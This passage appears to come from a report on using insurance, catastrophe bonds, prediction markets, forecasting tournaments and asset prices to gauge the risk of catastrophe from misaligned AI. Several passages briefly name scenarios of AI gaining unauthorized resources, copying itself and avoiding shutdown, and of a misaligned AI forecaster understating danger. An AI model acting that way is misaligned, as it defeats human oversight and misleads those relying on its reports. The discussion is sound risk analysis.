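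In the nuclear insurance system that Trout and colleagues describe, private insurers pay the first $500 million or so of an accident's cost, all reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. Private insurers would therefore pay about 0.5% of the cost of a $100 billion accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that these insurers price each reactor site carefully and make a profit, but that policy limits protect them from the worst losses. Their premiums reflect the chance of a costly accident but contain almost no information about whether it would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Premiums for compulsory AI insurance with a similar limit would also contain almost no information about how far losses might exceed that limit.

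Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Victims could sue only the developer, who would have to carry insurance.

Insurers pool risks partly to avoid the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk wins the business by charging the least. Suppose five insurers estimate the yearly chance of a $500 million claim at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. If each offers to break even on its own estimate, the most optimistic wins with a premium of $2.5 million, although the average estimate would justify $7.5 million. Insurers who know this may add a large margin or stay out of the market. American nuclear insurers avoid the problem by sharing the business in a single pool. AI insurers could do the same, but a committee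 would then set the premium instead of competing traders.

Friedman (2025) goes further and proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that they have a reason to watch one another. Nuclear reactor operators already have this incentive, because an accident at one plant costs all of them money.

None of this helps with a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to deal with such disasters in advance, by awarding punitive damages after near misses. The arithmetic is simple:

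punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm) / chance of near miss

Suppose a company's AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm, and a 1% chance of a near miss. The expected catastrophic harm is $100 million a year. No court could collect $10 trillion from the company, but if a near miss cost it $10 billion in punitive damages, its expected payment would also be $100 million a year.

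If companies could insure against these punitive damages, the premium would reflect the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, perhaps even extinction. But insurers would base the premium on the awards they expected from judges and juries, who would have to rely on expert witnesses for the chance of catastrophe. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would rather limit or ban punitive damages to make AI easier to insure.

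### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers sell part of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of hurricane cover for a year. Investors put $100 million into a company set up for the purpose, which keeps the money in Treasury bills that earn 4%. The insurer adds a spread of 6%. If no hurricane meets the conditions in the contract that year, investors earn $10 million and get their $100 million back. If one does, the insurer takes some or all of the $100 million. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer doesn't have to rely on investors being able to pay after a hurricane.

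If the expected loss is 2% a year, investors in 100 such bonds would receive $600 million a year in spreads and lose $200 million on average. If each bond loses either all of its principal or none, the true annual probability of a loss is 2%, and someone who read the 6% spread as that probability would overstate it by a factor of three.

We can't divide every spread by three, because the multiple changes. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts the average spread at 6.63% and the average multiple at 2.29, down from 4.82 three years earlier. For a bond with an expected loss of 2%, that change alone would lower the spread from 9.6% to 4.6%, with investors accepting less money for the same risk.

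Multiples are also higher for rarer disasters. Some bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10, so a 5% spread could mean an expected loss of less than 0.5%. For hurricanes, investors can compare the spread with the expected loss from a model based on a long record of past storms. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes, so we would have to guess the multiple as well as the probability.

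### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The closest precedent for an AI catastrophe bond is probably the pandemic bonds the World Bank sold in 2017. Help came too late in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) says the bank's staff wanted a reliable source of money for the next outbreak. Investors provided $320 million through bonds and $105 million through swaps, private contracts with similar terms. The spreads below, from the World Bank (2017), are added to LIBOR, then a benchmark interest rate.

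| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and swaps | $275 million | $150 million |
| Spread on the bonds | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Diseases covered | Flu and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and similar viruses, and three other fevers |
| Share lost to COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |
| Amount paid | $45.84 million | $150 million |

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The countries eligible to borrow from the bank needed at least 250 deaths in total, and more than one country needed at least 20. Cases also had to be growing exponentially. COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020, and the independent company tracking the outbreak confirmed on April 17 that the disease had met every condition. The bank finished distributing the $195.84 million to 64 poor countries by the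 end of September.

That was slow for emergency aid, but the bonds worked better as a financial contract than their reputation suggests. The payout conditions relied on published figures from the World Health Organization, the investors' money was available, and the poor countries received nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. The bank still chose not to renew the cover after July 2020.

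The price was less useful as a forecast, and the model that came with the bonds was more informative. While the bank was marketing the Class A bonds, Artemis reported a modelled expected loss of 3.57%, and the final spread was 1.8 times that. Because that one spread covered both flu and coronaviruses, nobody could tell from it which of them investors feared more.

### Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

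AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes that AI developers sell their own catastrophe bonds. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and suggests that developers would have to pay investors 10% to 14%, which is a multiple of 5 to 7 by Artemis' definition. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers with better safety practices, as rated by independent auditors, would pay less.

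The hardest part is the trigger. AI Frontiers considers three kinds:

- A court award would be accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would be fast but might do little harm.
- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's reason to be careful.

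*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI catastrophe bonds don't exist yet because nobody has found a measurable event that everyone accepts as the trigger for a payout. Downtime, for example, is a poor measure of harm, because a model could go offline for a day and cost its users almost nothing, or quietly corrupt hospital records for months without going offline. The World Health Organization counted COVID-19 deaths, but no organization has the same standing to count deaths from AI.

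AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. I think this would be weak evidence. Investors might turn down a 14% spread because they expect to lose 5% a year and want three times that, or because they expect to lose only 2% but want eight times that. They might want the higher multiple because they don't trust the trigger or because the bond would fail just as their technology shares crashed. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than the developers do, so somebody would have to pay for an expensive assessment before the price was very informative.

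Even a successful AI catastrophe bond would tell us nothing about extinction, which would make safe bonds just as worthless.

### Why a bet on extinction has no useful price

A prediction market sells "Yes" shares that pay $1 if an event happens and "No" shares that pay $1 if it doesn't. If a Yes share costs 20 cents, traders think the event is roughly 20% likely. But a Yes share in human extinction would pay only after its owner had died, so it should trade near zero whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%.

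In practice the price might not fall that far. In a market on extinction by the end of 2040, about 14 years away, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy No shares. But at an interest rate of 3%, $1 paid in 14 years is worth only 1/1.03¹⁴, or about $0.66, today. If a Yes share costs 10 cents, a No share costs 90 cents and returns less than 1% a year, so the trader would do better with a bond. Nobody has a reason to correct a Yes price below 34 cents, so a price of 10 cents wouldn't show that anyone expected extinction.

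An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, as Kalshi has done. The Yes price should then fall to about zero, which is still not useful as a forecast.

Because nobody could collect on a bet after the world ended, some people pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. At an interest rate of 3%, $200 due in 13 years was worth about $136 in 2017, so the deal was good for Yudkowsky only if the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was at least 27%. But the bet is effectively a loan, and it works only if the lender trusts the borrower to repay. A market of strangers would need collateral, which would stop the pessimists from spending the money.

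The AI contracts traded for real money are mostly about business. In 2025, traders put millions of dollars into Polymarket contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a given month, as measured by scores on the Arena leaderboard. Kalshi and Polymarket have also listed contracts on when OpenAI would announce that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. These are easy to settle, but they forecast the announcement rather than the achievement, and OpenAI could announce early for publicity or avoid announcing for legal reasons. Manifold has hosted markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity, but people bet there with play money.

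### Bets on warnings and conditional bets

Traders can bet on disasters that people would survive, such as an AI-run cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage by 2028. The winners could spend their money, and the market would settle within a few years. The main legal obstacle in the United States is that regulators can block contracts on war, terrorism and certain other subjects, and these subjects might cover some of the most relevant disasters.

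We can't turn such a price into a forecast of extinction without also estimating how likely extinction is if the event happens and if it doesn't, and no market can supply those estimates. Suppose the cyberattack contract trades at 20 cents. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% if the attack happens and 2% if it doesn't should put the overall risk today at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Someone else might think the attack would frighten governments into acting and make extinction less likely. A low price for warning events also wouldn't reassure anyone who expects the first serious AI disaster to cause extinction.

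Conditional contracts could help with decisions. Suppose an exchange takes bets on whether an AI accident will kill 1,000 people by 2030, and refunds them all unless Congress passes a licensing law first. A second market takes the same bets but refunds them if Congress does pass the law. The difference between the two prices could easily mislead anyone who treats it as the effect of the law. If the chance of an accident is 6% with the law and 4% without it, the most likely reason is that Congress would pass the law only if AI had started to look dangerous.

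### Scoring forecasters against one another

Researchers can also pay people to forecast extinction without waiting to see whether it happens. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of another group that they can't talk to. If everyone expects the others to think hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. However, forecasters also score well if both groups make the same mistake.

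The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The table shows their median forecasts for AI up to 2100. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

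| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Spread evenly over 78 years, these extinction forecasts come to about 0.005% a year for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. The difference would change real interest rates by less than 0.04 percentage points, too little for bond yields to show which group investors agreed with.

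In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI argue for months with 11 skeptics, but their views barely converged. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap. That weakens the case for forecasting extinction from markets in warning events. Over the next thousand years, though, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%, so much of their dispute was about timing.

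The institute has since checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These errors are a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less, but the institute found no relation between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

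Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and use forecasts like these to set their fees. The forecasts would come from surveys of experts, with a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. The fees would depend heavily on which experts the government asked. If the government valued extinction at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, total fees would be about $5 billion a year using the superforecasters' median and about $39 billion using the AI experts'.

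## Estimating the probability of misaligned AI from prices

No contract on misaligned AI has a price that works as a forecast, so an estimate has to come from assets that people trade for other reasons. Making the estimate takes five steps: choosing the possible outcomes, writing down how each asset should respond to each outcome, removing the effect of other news, converting price-implied probabilities into actual ones, and comparing the result with forecasts from outside the market.

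### Choosing the outcomes

Misalignment is one reason an AI might do harm, but prices depend on the harm itself. If a misaligned AI shut down a power grid, share prices would probably fall about as far as if human hackers had done it. Prices can therefore be used to estimate the probability of misaligned AI only if its financial effects would differ from those of other outcomes.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe outcomes ranging from "cornucopia", in which AI makes people extremely rich, to extinction. Extinction could come as soon as a misaligned AI takes control, or years later, when it gains a new ability. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year. If the economy grew by 25% a year before a delayed extinction, that growth would add 25 percentage points to the real interest rate when σ = 1, while a 1% yearly chance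 of extinction would add only one percentage point.

Four outcomes are enough to show the main problems: growth that most people share, growth in which most people lose their incomes, a catastrophe that people survive, and extinction.

### Why one yield is not enough

The formula for real interest rates adds a term g/σ for expected growth and a term h for extinction hazard. If σ = 1, an extra percentage point of either raises the real rate by one point. A one-point rise in the real rate could therefore mean one point more expected growth, one point more hazard, or half a point more of each. It could also mean two points more growth and one point less hazard.

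Surveys of expected growth are of limited help. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected annual U.S. growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Suppose investors raised their growth expectations from 2.0% to 2.5% over the past year, while the ten-year real yield rose by 0.9 percentage points.

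| σ | Rise in yield due to growth | Change left for extinction hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 points | −0.1 points |
| 1 | 0.5 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 | 0.25 points | +0.65 points |

Whether fear of extinction rose or fell depends on σ. Deficits, data centers and central banks could also account for the whole remainder. The AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was equivalent to a hazard of about 0.04% a year, smaller than any number in the last column.

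Adding more maturities doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds two more unknowns, expected growth and extinction hazard for another period. Comparing countries helps a little. Extinction risk would raise real yields everywhere by about the same amount, so a rise in one country alone must have another cause. But a worldwide rise, like the one in 2026, could also come from a worldwide boom. The ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bond prices can show that something besides extinction risk has changed, but not that extinction risk has stayed the same.

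### What several prices could show

The table shows how each price should move if investors come to think an outcome is more likely. Crash options are short-term puts on a share index, and the insurance covers losses from AI.

| Price | Shared growth | Growth with lost incomes | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real yields | Up | Disputed | Down | Up |
| AI shares | Probably up | Up | Probably down | Down |
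| Other shares | Unclear | Up by less | Probably down | Down by less |
| Crash options | Little change | Little change | Up | Little change |
| Insurance | Little change | Little change | Up | Little change |

The first entry under lost incomes is disputed because Maresca's two models give opposite results. Yields fall if wage earners save in safe bonds, but rise if households compete to own AI.

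The entries for shares under lost incomes come from Chen's model and depend on the size of the boom. In the main example, output rises by 50% but the household ends up poorer, so it values AI shares as protection. If output tripled instead, the household would be 50% richer even with half its former share of output. AI companies' dividends would be 6.4 times as large, but each dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to the household. Those dividends would therefore be worth about 1.3 times as much to the household as today's, compared with about ten times in the main example. Other companies' dividends would be worth only about half as much as today's. A larger boom could therefore raise AI share prices by less and lower other share prices.

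Even with all five prices, several outcomes look alike:

- Extinction looks like an ordinary rise in real interest rates, because both raise yields and lower share prices.
- Shared growth looks like growth with lost incomes if households race to own AI, because yields and AI shares rise in both cases.
- Extinction and a survivable catastrophe together look like a survivable catastrophe alone, because their effects on yields partly cancel out.
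- A gradual loss of human control looks like growth for as long as companies keep earning more.

The survivable catastrophe has the most distinctive price pattern, with lower real yields and more expensive crash options and AI insurance. Fear of a war or a banking crisis could also lower yields and raise option prices, so the price of AI insurance matters most. But AI insurance also has the shortest price history, and insurers might stop selling it instead of charging more.

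### Removing other news

An event study removes some of the effect of other news by averaging over many dates. In their study of model releases, Andrews and Farboodi also adjusted for surprises in economic data, the VIX and the tone of economic news, including the values of each over the previous 15 days. Long-term yields still fell significantly around releases that brought forward the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI.

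This kind of adjustment can also remove the effect researchers are looking for. If an AI incident made investors fear a crash, the VIX would rise, and adjusting for it would treat their fear of AI as unrelated news.

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the extra yield that companies pay to borrow compared with the government. If faster AI progress had made investors more afraid of a survivable catastrophe, this gap should have widened around releases that brought the forecast forward. It widened around releases that pushed the forecast back, but narrowed slightly around those that brought it forward, though the narrowing was not significant. Greater fear of a survivable catastrophe is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in government yields around those releases. Lower expected growth, lost incomes and less fear of extinction could each still explain it.

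### From a price-implied probability to an actual one

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens next year, and its price relative to a safe bond implies a probability q. If money is worth m times as much after the disaster as otherwise, the actual probability is:

p = q / (q + (1 − q) × m)

If q is 7.5%, the actual probability is 7.5% when m is 1, 2.0% when m is 4 and 0.5% when m is 16. Under two common assumptions about marginal utility, m values of 4 and 16 both correspond to a halving of consumption, yet the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of four.

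The calculation also leaves out disasters that nobody survives. If a fifth of AI disasters would kill everyone, the formula would give roughly four-fifths of the true probability. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which discusses whether AI shares are in a bubble, notes that price-implied probabilities also depend on other factors, such as how easy an asset is to trade.

Wachter and Wachter have made a similar calculation for a good outcome. From share valuations, they estimate a roughly 4% chance each year after 2030 of another boom in AI productivity, or about one in three over a decade. Their model doesn't include extinction. If a boom could also kill everyone, explaining the same share prices would probably require a higher chance of a boom.

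### How markets compare with other forecasters

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
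|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

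Todd chose which forecasts to score, and two of the four in the table are his own, but the errors are too large and too consistent for his selection to explain them. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

No one seems to have scored market prices against these surveys. Bond yields would be hard to score because they reflect expected growth more than expected AI abilities, and people disagree about how those abilities would affect growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, disagreement about AI abilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts of AI's economic effects, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

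Experts in the survey expected growth of about 4% a year by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Economists gave such rapid progress a 14% chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If investors agreed with both figures and expected 2.5% growth otherwise, the chance of rapid progress would add only 0.2 percentage points to real yields with σ = 1, compared with 1.5 points if rapid progress were certain. Investors could therefore have foreseen most of the progress that surprised the forecasters without anyone being able to tell from bond yields.

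Chow and colleagues concluded in January 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI within ten years. The investors' forecast can't be fully judged until 2033. So far, growth has been ordinary, as they expected, but AI abilities have improved much faster than most people expected.

Share prices would allow an earlier test. If investors had foreseen AI companies' revenue better than the superforecasters did, the shares should have risen before the revenue arrived and moved little when companies reported it. If the shares jumped after each report, investors were surprised too. The reported 47% return of Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is weak evidence that investors were surprised, because it is only one successful fund and some of the return was a reward for taking risk.

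AI systems now offer a cheaper comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone monitoring the risk could therefore request new AI forecasts every day. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that AI's success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a pause would change the chance of a disaster. A misaligned AI forecaster might also have a reason to understate the danger.

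### If governments act on the price

A price that worked as a warning could stop working once governments relied on it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study a regulator who uses a company's share price to decide whether to intervene. If investors expect intervention to help a weak company, its shares can cost as much as those of a healthier company that will get no help, so the regulator can't tell from the price alone which company is weak.

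The same could happen with a pause in AI training. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a certain disaster next year, and a dollar is worth about the same whether or not the disaster happens, so the price equals the probability. Suppose also that the government promises to pause training if the price is above five cents, and that a pause would cut the probability of the disaster by 80%.

| Danger without a pause | Price if traders expect no pause | Price if traders expect a pause | Result of the rule |
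|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 cents | 0.4 cents | No pause |
| 10% | 10 cents | 2 cents | No consistent price |
| 20% | 20 cents | 4 cents | No consistent price |
| 30% | 30 cents | 6 cents | Pause |

If the danger without a pause is 10% and traders expect a pause, they will pay only two cents. That is below the trigger, so the government will not pause and the contract is worth ten cents. But at ten cents the government would pause, so neither price can hold. The rule works only if the danger without a pause is below 5% or above 25%.

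In practice, the price might stay at about five cents while traders guessed whether the government would impose a pause. For the price to be five cents, they would have to put the chance of a pause at 62.5% if the danger were 10%, and at about 94% if it were 20%. A price of five cents could therefore reflect any danger from 5% to 25%.

Judgment works better than a fixed rule only if the government has good information of its own. Suppose traders know that the government wants to pause whenever the danger is above 5%. A price of two cents could then mean either a 2% danger and no pause or a 10% danger and a pause. Similarly, a danger just above 5% gives the same one-cent price as a danger of 1%. These dangers are about four points apart, so to always distinguish them, the government needs an estimate that is never wrong by more than two points. Bond and colleagues prove a general version of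 this condition. If the regulator's information is much worse than that, no consistent price exists, and they suggest trading might break down.

They also consider several remedies. The regulator could publish its own estimate, or watch the prices of both shares and debt, but neither helps if the regulator's information is poor. Another remedy is a second contract that pays if the regulator intervenes. In the example, a disaster contract at two cents and a pause contract near $1 would imply a danger of 10%. This works only if both contracts are actively traded.

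Banking provides some evidence that the problem is real. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings, presumably because investors expected the regulator to step in.

If the government acts on the price, it could also discourage traders from researching the risk. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein 2009) argues that speculators may then have less reason to trade on what they know. A trader who discovers that the risk is 10% might buy the disaster contract at four cents. If the purchase alerts the government, which then pauses training, the contract will be worth only two cents.

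AI shares behave differently because a pause would lower their price instead of raising it. Bond and colleagues find that a price stays informative in such cases if the regulator interprets it sensibly. Pausing whenever the price fell below a fixed level would still be risky. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 without a pause and $70 with one, and the government will impose a pause if they fall below $80. If everyone expects no pause, the price stays at $100 and the government doesn't act. But if everyone expects one, the price falls to $70 and triggers the pause, even though the danger hasn't increased.

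### What a monitor could report

A monitoring office could usefully publish three things each month:

- changes in AI shares after adjusting for the wider market, with the companies that moved most
- the price of a fixed amount of insurance against AI losses, and how many insurers still offer it
- the range of extinction probabilities that would fit the real yield under different assumptions about growth, σ and other influences

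The office could put survey forecasts beside these figures to show where markets and forecasters disagree. It should not combine everything into one probability of misaligned AI, because the result would depend mostly on its own assumptions.

False alarms would be common. If the office followed five unrelated prices and raised an alarm whenever any of them had a daily change among its most extreme 5%, it would raise an alarm on about 57 of the 252 trading days in a year.

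A stricter monitor could sound an alarm only for a combined pattern that occurs by chance on 1% of trading days, which would still give about 2.5 false alarms a year. If real news of danger came once every five years and the monitor caught it 80% of the time, only about one alarm in 17 would be real. A monitor strict enough to give only one false alarm every four years would miss more real dangers. If it caught half of them, about two alarms in seven would be real.

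Recent events give a rough idea of how such alarms would work. A rule that flagged any day when chip shares fell at least three percentage points more than the wider market would have gone off on at least three days: after the export controls of April 2025, on September 14, 2026, after Amodei's warning, and during the sell-off of November 5. But chip shares usually move more than the market. If they normally move twice as much, a rule that adjusted for this would have flagged only September 14. That is encouraging, because only that day had prominent news about AI danger, but investors may have been reacting to the proposed slowdown instead. It is also easy to find a rule that fits events that have already happened.

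Real yields would be a worse warning signal. A rule that flagged any rise of at least 0.9 percentage points in a long-term real yield within a year would have produced warnings in both 2022 and 2026, when inflation, borrowing and central banks were more likely causes of the rise than fear of extinction.

With so many false alarms, the response to each one should be cheap. If each alarm led to a $1 million review of recent incidents and safety tests, 2.5 false alarms a year would cost $2.5 million. A review would also give the government the independent information it needs to interpret the price.
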